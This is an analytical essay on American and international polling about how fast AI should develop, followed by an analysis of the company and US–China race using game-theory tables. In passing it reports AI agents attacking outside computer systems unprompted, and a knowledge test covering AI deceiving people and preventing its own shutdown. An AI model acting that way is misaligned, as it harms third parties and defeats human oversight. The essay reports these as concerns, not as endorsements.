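In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out, Vox reported a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in which 72% wanted to slow the development of AI and 8% wanted to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stricter regulation, sponsored the poll. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative they were offered.

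The 72% from 2023 can't show whether support for slowing down has since risen or fallen, because the two 2026 polls differ by 22 points. Support has fallen by 17 points when measured against CBS News and YouGov's 55%, but risen by 5 when measured against Quinnipiac's 77%. The 2023 poll does show that people wanted a slowdown before the security incidents of 2026 and the AI industry's own debate about its pace.

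Repeated polls on related questions suggest a modest rise in unease. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 63% of registered voters told Fox News in December 2025 that they were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Neither question is about speed, and people can worry more about AI without changing their minds about how fast it should go.

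### Democrats and Republicans

Supporters of the two parties gave fairly similar answers in the first half of 2026, but their answers differed much more by the autumn. The table gives the share of each group who said that AI was moving too fast or, in the CBS News/YouGov poll, that companies should slow down or stop. AP-NORC counted independents who lean toward a party with that party.

| Poll (2026) | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between parties |
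|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 64% | 60% | 54% | 10 points |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 77% | 69% | 68% | 9 |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 71% | 59% | 66% | 5 |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 68% | 58% | 41% | 27 |
| AP-NORC, September | 76% | – | 54% | 22 |
| Economist/YouGov, October | 82% | 74% | 59% | 23 |

The two YouGov polls with nearly the same wording give the best comparison over time. Between late May and early October, the share saying "too quickly" rose by 11 points among Democrats and fell by 7 among Republicans, so the gap grew by 18 points. If each poll had roughly 450 to 500 supporters of each party, the margin of error on that change is about 12 points. The switch to registered voters could account for part of that growth, but CBS News and AP-NORC polls with quite different questions also found wide gaps in September.

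Politics is a plausible explanation. In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Hendrix notes that Democrats began attacking his resistance to AI regulation in the midterm campaign. Voters often take cues from their party's leaders on subjects they haven't thought much about. The timing fits this explanation, but polls of different people at different times can't show that the leaders changed anyone's mind.

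In the AP-NORC poll and YouGov's October poll, most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. But in the CBS News/YouGov poll, only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. Some Republicans evidently think AI is moving too fast but don't want companies to slow down, perhaps because they care more about competition with China.

### Young and old

The polls disagree about which age group is more worried. YouGov (2026) reports that in early May, 64% of adults under 30 and 79% of those 65 and older said AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC found the reverse in September. According to the Associated Press story, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, people under 30 were more concerned than those 60 or older. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, gives the figures as 70% and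 60%. She describes these people as wanting AI slowed, but AP-NORC asked only whether it was developing too fast.

Comparisons between age groups are shaky because the subgroups are small, but chance alone probably can't explain why the share saying AI is moving too fast was 15 points higher among older people in one poll and 10 points higher among young adults in another. Young adults may have become more worried over the summer. A large drop in worry among older people in the same months is harder to explain, so differences in how the pollsters find respondents may matter more.

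Wording can also change which age group seems more cautious. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. About eight in ten chose careful development, and Balara reports that voters under 30 were more likely to do so than those 65 and above. A month later, Fox News asked whether the use of AI was moving too quickly, and older voters were among the most likely to say yes, according to its *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026). Older voters may find AI's spread through daily life unsettling and still want their country to stay ahead of its rivals.

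The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) gives results by generation for the poll that Axios reported. From oldest to youngest, 91% of baby boomers, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z wanted companies to go slowly, so worry does not rise or fall steadily with age.

Young people use AI the most, but in Pew's survey 48% of adults under 30 expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those 50 and older. Concern about jobs may be one reason. YouGov found in May that 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on, even though this age group was the least likely to say AI was moving too fast.

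### People who use AI and people who don't

Bryson Gillette found that 39% of people who use AI tools every day supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, one of the highest shares of any group. Support was also 39% among technology workers and 52% among people who work in AI or machine learning. People who had never used AI, or had used it only once or twice, put an immediate pause among their three most favored policies, but daily, weekly and monthly users did not.

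Daily users still wanted AI to be regulated. The three approaches they supported most were regulating it like software, regulating it like medicines, and developing it slowly under heavy regulation. Familiarity seems to make people more tolerant of fast development without making them want it unregulated. Distrust of AI might also lead people to use it less. Of the people who opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, 30% had never used an AI tool.

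Gender may also explain some of this pattern. Men made up 64% of those willing to let expert-level AI development continue under current conditions, and women made up 56% of those opposed. In Fox News' December poll, women were also more likely than men to favor a slower pace.

### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most countries, at least when the questions are broad. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was about a third in the median country and about one in six in South Korea.

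That survey did not include China. In polling by the market research firm Ipsos, published in Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index*, more than four in five Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, about twice the share of Americans. Indonesians and Thais were nearly as positive as the Chinese, while Canadians and the Dutch were close to Americans. Ipsos polls online, and its samples in China and several other middle-income countries are more urban and better educated than the population, so the results probably overstate enthusiasm there.

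A 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found a similar divide, with people in emerging economies more willing to trust AI than people in rich ones. But people can be hopeful about AI and still want rules for it. About 70% of respondents across all the countries thought AI needed regulation. In Britain, a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about seven in ten people would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it.

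These figures cover excitement, trust, benefits and regulation, but none of them measures opinions about speed, and those opinions can't be inferred from them. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey saw good reasons to develop advanced AI, and most also supported a pause, so people in Seoul or Shanghai who are hopeful about AI might still want their developers to slow down.

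## How firm and how informed these opinions are

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), AP-NORC's summary of its September poll, calls Americans wary of the pace of AI development. On its own, the poll's 64% majority proves little more than that. Campaigners need separate evidence for each of the further claims they often want it to support: that people would vote on the issue, back a particular law, or accept losses to slow AI down.

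### Answers made up on the spot

Some people have no view until an interviewer asks for one. They then pick an answer that sounds sensible, and might pick another next week. Poll results don't distinguish these answers from opinions people have held for years. The best way to detect them is to ask the same people again a few months later. Each poll on the pace of AI reports only one round of answers, so we can't tell how many respondents would give the same answer again.

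A rougher test is to let people say they are unsure. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI, 49% said AI development was too fast, 30% said the pace was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. Pew's February 2026 poll is stronger evidence because it also let people say they weren't sure, and a majority still said "too quickly".

Answers about what to do look much less steady. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute offered 1,007 likely voters pairs of policies. A ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe, beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. The same ban lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. Someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no rules least would give both answers, so voters weren't necessarily answering at random. Roughly 42% of voters (63 − 21) preferred the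 ban only when the alternative was no rules at all, so an advocate who quotes the 63% alone is mostly counting people who would rather have standards.

### How pollsters ask, and who pays them

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with whatever a pollster reads out. Between 82% and 86% of the institute's respondents agreed with three statements about controlling AI, one of which called for a guaranteed off switch on the most powerful systems. When they had to choose between federal oversight and a lighter alternative, 62% to 78% chose oversight. The proposals differed, and an off switch is hard to oppose in any format, so agreement bias can't explain the whole gap. The institute presented one policy, a formal review before release, in both formats, and the results were similar. When it stood alone, 65% supported it, and 68% chose it over a light-touch approach.

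The polls on pace have less of this problem because respondents can answer "too slow" or "about right" as well as "too fast", instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

Sponsor effects are harder to rule out. Whoever pays for a poll usually has a say in the questions, their order and the headline figure, and both the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute want stricter controls on AI. The sharpest criticism of this kind concerned Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), published in March. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors rapid innovation, points out that the last slide revealed the poll's purpose, which was to find which rhetoric about AI increases support for Democrats. One question offered a choice between help for workers, even if it limited tech companies' profits, and incentives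 for those companies, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. ITIF also objects that the report led with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and gave little prominence to a near-even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future.

The complaint about the polls' wording is fair, since few people will choose profits over jobs. But ITIF accepts that the underlying anxieties are real, and the sponsors' interests can't explain the majority on AI's speed, because Pew, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC also found a majority and don't campaign for AI laws.

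### How much AI weighs with voters

An issue's measured salience, the weight it carries when people vote or act, depends heavily on whether the pollster brings it up. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* asks Americans to name the country's biggest problem in their own words. In September 2026, 1% gave answers that Gallup files under "advancement of computers/technology", compared with 30% who named the government or poor leadership and 13% the cost of living. People worried about losing their jobs to AI might have named unemployment instead, but only 1% of respondents gave that answer.

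Many more people call AI an important issue when a survey lists it as an option. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, including 54% of those supporting Democratic candidates and 34% of those supporting Republicans. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, far behind the economy (84%) and about level with guns (45%) and abortion (46%). According to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, AP-NORC found that about four in ten voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, half as many as said the same of action on living costs.

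The highest figure comes from a question about AI alone, which didn't require voters to weigh it against other priorities. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 77% of voters told Fox News in May that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

These differences help explain why commentators drew opposite conclusions from Blue Rose's polling in the first half of 2026. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* stressed that AI wasn't among Americans' 20 most important issues, although it was rising in importance faster than any other issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* said that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Both can be true if those three issues were also outside the top 20.

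Signing a petition is a stricter test of people's opinions than answering a survey. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and offered them three real Change.org petitions about AI and automation. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but about 3% did. That rate would still produce millions of signatures across a whole country, but more than nine in ten of those who said they would sign did not.

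### Support for slowing down when it has a cost

Trade-off questions include a drawback of the cautious option. The table shows three, including one from the Axios Harris poll discussed earlier. Vox reported the 2023 question, which comes from a YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall describe Gallup's survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology.

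| Poll | Cautious option and its cost | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, September 2023 | Restrict how powerful AI models can become, at the risk that American companies fall behind China | Disagree | 67% to 14% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Create AI slowly and get it right, even if breakthroughs come later | Go quickly, even if that means mistakes | 77% to 23% |
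| Gallup/SCSP | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if capabilities develop more slowly | Develop capabilities as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9%, 11% unsure |

The 2023 survey used five versions of the argument that America should build powerful AI before China does, and most respondents rejected each one. One odd phrase is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, though the same sponsor commissioned all five questions. Gallup's partner, if anything, had reason to hope for a public more eager to compete. Change Research asked about China again in April 2026. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. More Republicans favored regulation on those terms than opposed it.

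People who choose caution may still want their country to stay ahead in AI. Vigers and Lall report that 79% considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important. Together these make 77%, so the two surveys may agree more than the 43% figure alone suggests. Most Americans seem to want the country to lead in AI, but fewer seem willing to make sacrifices for it.

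AP-NORC asked people to rate several government priorities separately, so a respondent could call all of them very important. The ratings still differed clearly. The Los Angeles Times reports that about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while about half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

Support for slowing down therefore holds up when a question mentions a drawback, at least a vague one. None of these questions specified how many years a treatment might be delayed or what a Chinese lead would mean in practice, and nobody had to give anything up. The Gallup and Axios Harris questions also mentioned a drawback of moving fast. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which commits people to less than a new law would. It is hard to predict from these results how people would answer a tougher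 question that put numbers on both sides.

### What happens when people learn more

If people want AI slowed only because they know little about it, information should change their minds. Few experiments have tested this, and the best of them deal mainly with jobs.

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no timeline. Together, the three forecast groups worried more about technological unemployment than the fourth, but didn't differ from it in their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Nearer dates generally had no more effect than distant ones. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025),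 only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly by itself, perhaps because it was the most believable.

With about 610 people per group, the survey could have missed a real shift of 4 or 5 points on a yes-or-no question. It also dates from March 2024, when there was much less visible progress to support a forecast for 2026.

Battiston and colleagues used a larger sample and found small effects on policy views. Some participants read a fictitious politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation. Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The balanced and optimistic statements each made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, so the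 balanced one increased support for government action but made people less willing to act themselves.

The study that found the largest change in opinion also has the weakest design. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion at Harvard University about whether AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The audience's median estimate of that risk, if nobody restrained AI development, rose from 50% to 70%, and people who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the danger, and there was no comparison group.

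None of these studies told people how fast AI had improved and then measured whether they wanted it slowed. Researchers have registered another experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, with 1,500 planned participants.

Comparisons between more and less knowledgeable people are easier to find but harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that adults with high scores on its AI knowledge test were more likely than others to consider the risks good reasons not to develop advanced AI. The test covered AI's ability to deceive people and to prevent its own shutdown. People who score well on those items have, almost by definition, heard about the dangers, so the link between knowledge and caution is partly built into the test. The result still suggests that being well informed about AI does not reassure everyone.

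Battiston and colleagues also found that only 24% of respondents picked the correct explanation of how chatbots work from three options. People can object to losing their jobs without knowing this, but they need some knowledge of the technology to choose between a pause, a testing rule and a limit on computing power. This is one more reason to give the general majorities more weight than the figures for particular policies.

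### Using AI more and liking it less

Americans have taken up AI quickly while their opinion of it has worsened. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never used AI in their everyday personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, and daily use rose from 14% to 21%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on work with Bentley University, reports that 39% thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. The share who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI also rose, from 64% to 70% in two years.

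Part of this rise in negative opinion is a return to an earlier level, since the figure for harm was already 40% in 2023. Among adults under 30, however, the change is new. The share who saw more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

The two trends are compatible because people can use a tool without approving of what it does to society. A student may find a chatbot useful for an essay and still fear that it will take the job she is studying for. In one year, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75%. People also use AI without trusting it much. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% used it for research, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time.

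People may be growing more worried partly because AI is improving. Gallup found that the share of people who think AI is worse than humans at driving, financial advice and medical advice had fallen by 5 to 7 points since 2023. A more capable AI is a better assistant but also a more serious competitor for work. However, Gallup interviewed different people each year, so it can't show that those who noticed the improvement were the ones who became more negative about AI.

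### Wanting rules but trusting neither party

Polls on which party would handle AI better contradict one another. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, Democrats led by 51% to 46%. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September poll by The New York Times and Siena in which Republicans led by 42% to 40%. Both leads were within the margin of error. According to the Los Angeles Times, about four in ten people rejected both parties when AP-NORC gave them that option, and only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own. The Washington Times (2026) describes similar distrust in an NBC News poll, in which voters said by 57% to 34% that AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

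Distrust extends to government in general. In January, 63% of voters told Fox News that they lacked faith in the federal government to regulate AI properly, a share that has changed little since 2023.

People can still want rules when they doubt the rule-makers, especially if they trust the companies even less. In December 2025, Fox News reported that 28% of voters wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In total, 61% chose some part of government, though they disagreed about which part. That is almost the same as the 62% who chose government-led over company-led safety standards in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

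Many people would prefer to have non-politicians oversee AI. In the Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to. Low trust in the parties may affect elections more than policy, because a voter who wants AI regulated but expects neither party to do it well has little reason to choose a candidate based on that issue.

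### The speed or the future on offer

Someone who says AI is moving too fast may want the same future later, or may not want it at all. Blue Rose's November 2026 survey, which Teslo discusses, helps distinguish these views because it asked about futures that AI developers describe as success. In the survey, 65% opposed a world without work and 20% welcomed it, about 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right", and that making AI safe would not by itself make this future popular.

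For many people, then, the objection goes beyond speed. But the survey doesn't show that most want AI progress to end for good. While 58% would have pushed the button to stop AI from advancing, 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all, so at least 13% would have pushed it without ruling out such agents forever. Far fewer people choose "stop" when a pollster also offers slowing down, so some of those who would have pushed the button would probably accept a slowdown instead.

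Dislike of a world without work may also depend on who would own the machines. The Bully Pulpit's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports another Blue Rose survey, in which 12,000 Americans imagined robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Its main conclusion was that people want the gains shared broadly and equally. Slower AI progress would give governments time to arrange that, but it would not help someone who values work for its own sake.

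Many in the AI industry think they have a communication problem. Axios notes that AI's boosters believe public awareness lags behind the technology, and The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, describes companies deciding after the midterms that they had to change their message. Its writer calls this view patronizing. He argues that people understand what the companies are offering and dislike it. When people face a layoff or a higher electricity bill today, the companies promise to cure diseases someday. He concedes that some complaints, such as those about data centers' water use, have a weak basis, so better information might change some minds.

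The experiment by Battiston and colleagues gives the industry limited encouragement. An optimistic statement promising higher productivity and new jobs made people 8.3 points more likely to offer pro-market arguments, but it reduced demand for government intervention by less than a third of that. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention by more than twice as much as the optimistic one reduced it. One short text is a poor guide to the effect of a long advertising campaign, but a campaign would also face opponents with the more persuasive message.

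## The argument that companies and governments are in an unsupervised race

Many people who build frontier AI say that it is moving too fast and that they can't slow down while others keep going. Advocates of outside control turn this complaint into an argument with four premises:

1. Each developer speeds up because its rivals do.
2. Governments do the same, above all those of the United States and China.
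3. The extra speed makes a serious accident or misuse more likely.
4. No body outside the companies can slow them down.

If all four claims are true, nobody has chosen or can correct the present pace. But companies can also hurry for reasons unrelated to rivals. They are racing only to the extent that they would go more slowly if they didn't fear falling behind.

### Pressure between companies

The best-known version of the argument comes from Amodei, who heads one of the competing companies. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and make AI's risks worse. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense. He changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely by helping to build its own successors, and because AI agents at more than one company had attacked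 outside computer systems without anyone asking them to.

Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and he wanted democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge within hours.

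AI company employees had asked for a slowdown earlier, in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published at the end of July. It urged the US government to back an international effort to "deliberately pace" AI, and more than 1,200 people signed it. Some signatories help set the pace of AI development themselves. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a hostile commentary, lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer among them.

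Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both of gambling with people's lives. An opinion article by the European campaign group Eumans, published by Eunews, summarizes his interviews. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a rival, but he worried about the pressure on teams to skip oversight steps. He described colleagues who shared his fears but had come to accept the race as a given.

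Executives have a motive to talk this way, because a company can excuse almost anything by saying that its rivals leave it no choice. Anthropic's share prospectus is better evidence, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's scathing blog post, the prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's capability gains relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The leading companies are also close together. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

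Rivalry is only one reason to hurry. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. Anyone who believes that would want to move quickly even without competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, stresses market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. AI's growing role in AI research would also continue if a rival closed down, and METR thought that role was responsible for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up.

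Anthropic has itself added to the pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy pushes others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety.

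The evidence supports a moderate version of the first premise. A company has more to lose by slowing down when it has rivals, but nobody knows how fast it would go without them.

### Pressure between governments

The Trump administration openly describes its AI policy as a race. It presents its AI Action Plan, which aims at "global AI dominance", as a roadmap to victory. When Amodei asked for a slowdown, Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A Los Angeles Times column, *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning*, reports that Vice President JD Vance called the industry's requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, told the companies they were free to slow down on their own.

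Beijing didn't welcome Amodei's essay either. Alberto writes that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", and that the newspaper *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to keep American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. The foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". It objected partly to Amodei's wish to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. These replies show how much Beijing resents American policy, but they are poor evidence of how fast it wants its own developers to go or whether it would join a slowdown binding on both countries.

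European leaders also talk about racing, though Europe is further behind. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, took the warnings seriously and offered to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models. She also said Europe needed far more computing capacity to "stay in the race".

The United States has no single view on how fast AI should advance. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, called for a pause at the same conference where Steve Bannon, a Trump loyalist on the right, rejected the idea that anyone who wants to slow down supports China. U.S. policy on the pace of AI therefore depends partly on who holds office.

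The race is also lopsided. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the American frontier, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They can train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American researchers have shown to work, and avoid repeating failed experiments. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers will lose some of that help.

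The two races are connected. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. A six-week delay would use up between a fifth and a quarter of a six-to-seven-month lead if Chinese developers carried on at full speed, though they would probably slow a little as well.

### Whether speed adds to the danger

Speed is dangerous when companies make models more capable faster than they learn to test and control them. How much a slower pace would help depends on what developers would do with the extra time. Amodei compares studying the models of 2023 for signs of dangerous behavior to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models were too weak to deceive anyone or act by themselves. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn from them. He believes another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability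 could greatly reduce the risk.

That is an informed judgment, but nobody has measured how much the risk falls with each extra month. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5 to 10%. The researchers were estimating the danger of the technology, so someone could accept their figure and still think that a slower pace would only postpone the catastrophe.

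Anthropic's delay shows how a company can use the time. The company put off its next model's pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, began moving more than 100 others, and fixed over 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities. If better security stops a thief from copying a powerful model, the delay will have reduced a danger. Smaller-scale research continued, however, so the company won't lose six full weeks of progress.

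Delay has drawbacks too. Dossier asks whether officials would tell a man with advanced cancer that an international committee had held up his treatment. Amodei warns that an authoritarian state might build the most powerful systems first. Both points can justify accepting some of the risk of racing, though neither shows that racing is safe. The premise is plausible, then, as long as developers spend the extra time on safety and a less careful rival doesn't take the lead.

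### Stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas

The usual explanation for why companies and governments don't slow down, even if they would all prefer a slower race, is that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both cooperated.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang describe two linked problems, one between companies and another between Washington and Beijing. They argue that both are better understood as a stag hunt, a parable from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects somebody else to leave will settle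 for one. The stag is a period of slower progress long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that a company or country gets by racing on alone.

To see the difference, suppose two developers must each choose whether to pace themselves or race. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | 4 for each | Developer 0, rival 3 |
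| **Developer races** | Developer 3, rival 0 | 2 for each |

If the developer thinks its rival will pace with probability p, it can expect these scores:

Pacing: 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

Racing: 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = p + 2

Pacing is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, which means p ≥ 2/3. A developer who thinks the other has only a 50% chance of pacing expects 2 points from pacing and 2.5 from racing, so it will race, even though a shared slowdown would give it the most points. Neither developer can gain by switching alone, whether both are racing or both are pacing.

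If the score for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2 × (1 − p) = 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every possible value of p. This turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because even a developer who is certain that its rival will pace does better by racing, with 5 points instead of 4.

The two games need different remedies. In a stag hunt, reliable information may be enough, because a developer who can see that its rival has slowed down will want to slow down too. Landemore and Tang call this assurance and say it requires verification and a witness whom all the rivals believe. They propose a citizens' assembly as the witness. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer who sees its rival slow down will race anyway, so somebody has to punish it. A 2-point penalty for racing alone would cut the reward for doing so from 5 to 3 and turn the game back into a stag hunt.

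Trust becomes harder as more companies join the race. If six companies are racing and a single defector can undo the others' restraint, each company has five others to worry about. For all five to hold back with a probability of two-thirds, each must be about 92% likely to do so, assuming that they decide independently. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports Amodei's similar argument that self-regulation isn't enough because one company that breaks the rules could endanger the public.

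Companies also choose more than once whether to slow down. A developer that has slowed down can speed up again if a rival cheats, and this threat can deter cheating even in a prisoner's dilemma. But it works only if developers notice cheating early and a short lead isn't decisive. AI that could build its own successors might make a lead of a few weeks permanent.

### Telling the two games apart

Landemore and Tang assume that every player prefers the stag, which is the point in dispute. The most direct test would be to see what a developer did when confident that its rivals had slowed down. The stag hunt would be the better description if the developer slowed down too, and the prisoner's dilemma would be if it kept racing in secret. Nobody can run this test properly until outsiders can verify how fast each developer is going.

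Public statements in favor of slowing down don't show which game developers are playing. In either game, a developer gains if its rival slows down, so even one that intends to race has reason to make such statements. Tech Trenches recalls that Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, and dismisses it as a promise the company would never have to keep. But a developer in a stag hunt, willing to slow down if its rivals did, would make the same offer.

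Anthropic's delay is more informative because the company acted before it had any assurance from the others. In both versions of the table, a developer that paces while its rival races gets nothing and would have done better to race. Anthropic may have expected others to follow, or may have wanted better security for its own sake. The delay may also have hurt the company less than the table assumes. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

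The case for pacing depends heavily on how much a side loses by pacing alone. If pacing alone scores 1 instead of 0, pacing becomes worthwhile when the rival is 50% likely to pace, not 67%. ChinaTalk's findings suggest that this loss would be limited in the race between countries. It concludes that restricting the computing power or methods of American developers would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer safety tests before release would probably preserve the lead, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by only 1 or 2%. mtslive's *America First* also suggests that coordination among American companies would slow foreign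 open models, but calls this speculation.

The reward for racing alone is harder to estimate. If competitors catch up within months, as they have so far, a lead has limited value. If the first company or country to automate AI research can stay ahead forever, the reward could easily exceed that of a shared slowdown. The comparison also depends on how dangerous the players think AI is. Trump has called the danger a hoax, and a leader who believes that will see little value in slowing down together.

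One such player is enough to keep everyone racing. Suppose Beijing has the scores in the table, but Washington gives itself 5 for racing while Beijing does not. Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, knowing this, will race too, because racing gives it 2 points instead of none. Better information would then make Beijing more certain that it should race.

The stag hunt plausibly describes the race between American companies, since their leaders say they fear the same thing and several have signed or endorsed calls to pace AI development. For the race between the American and Chinese governments, Trump's public statements fit the prisoner's dilemma better, although the White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

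### A race that talk creates, or one worth winning

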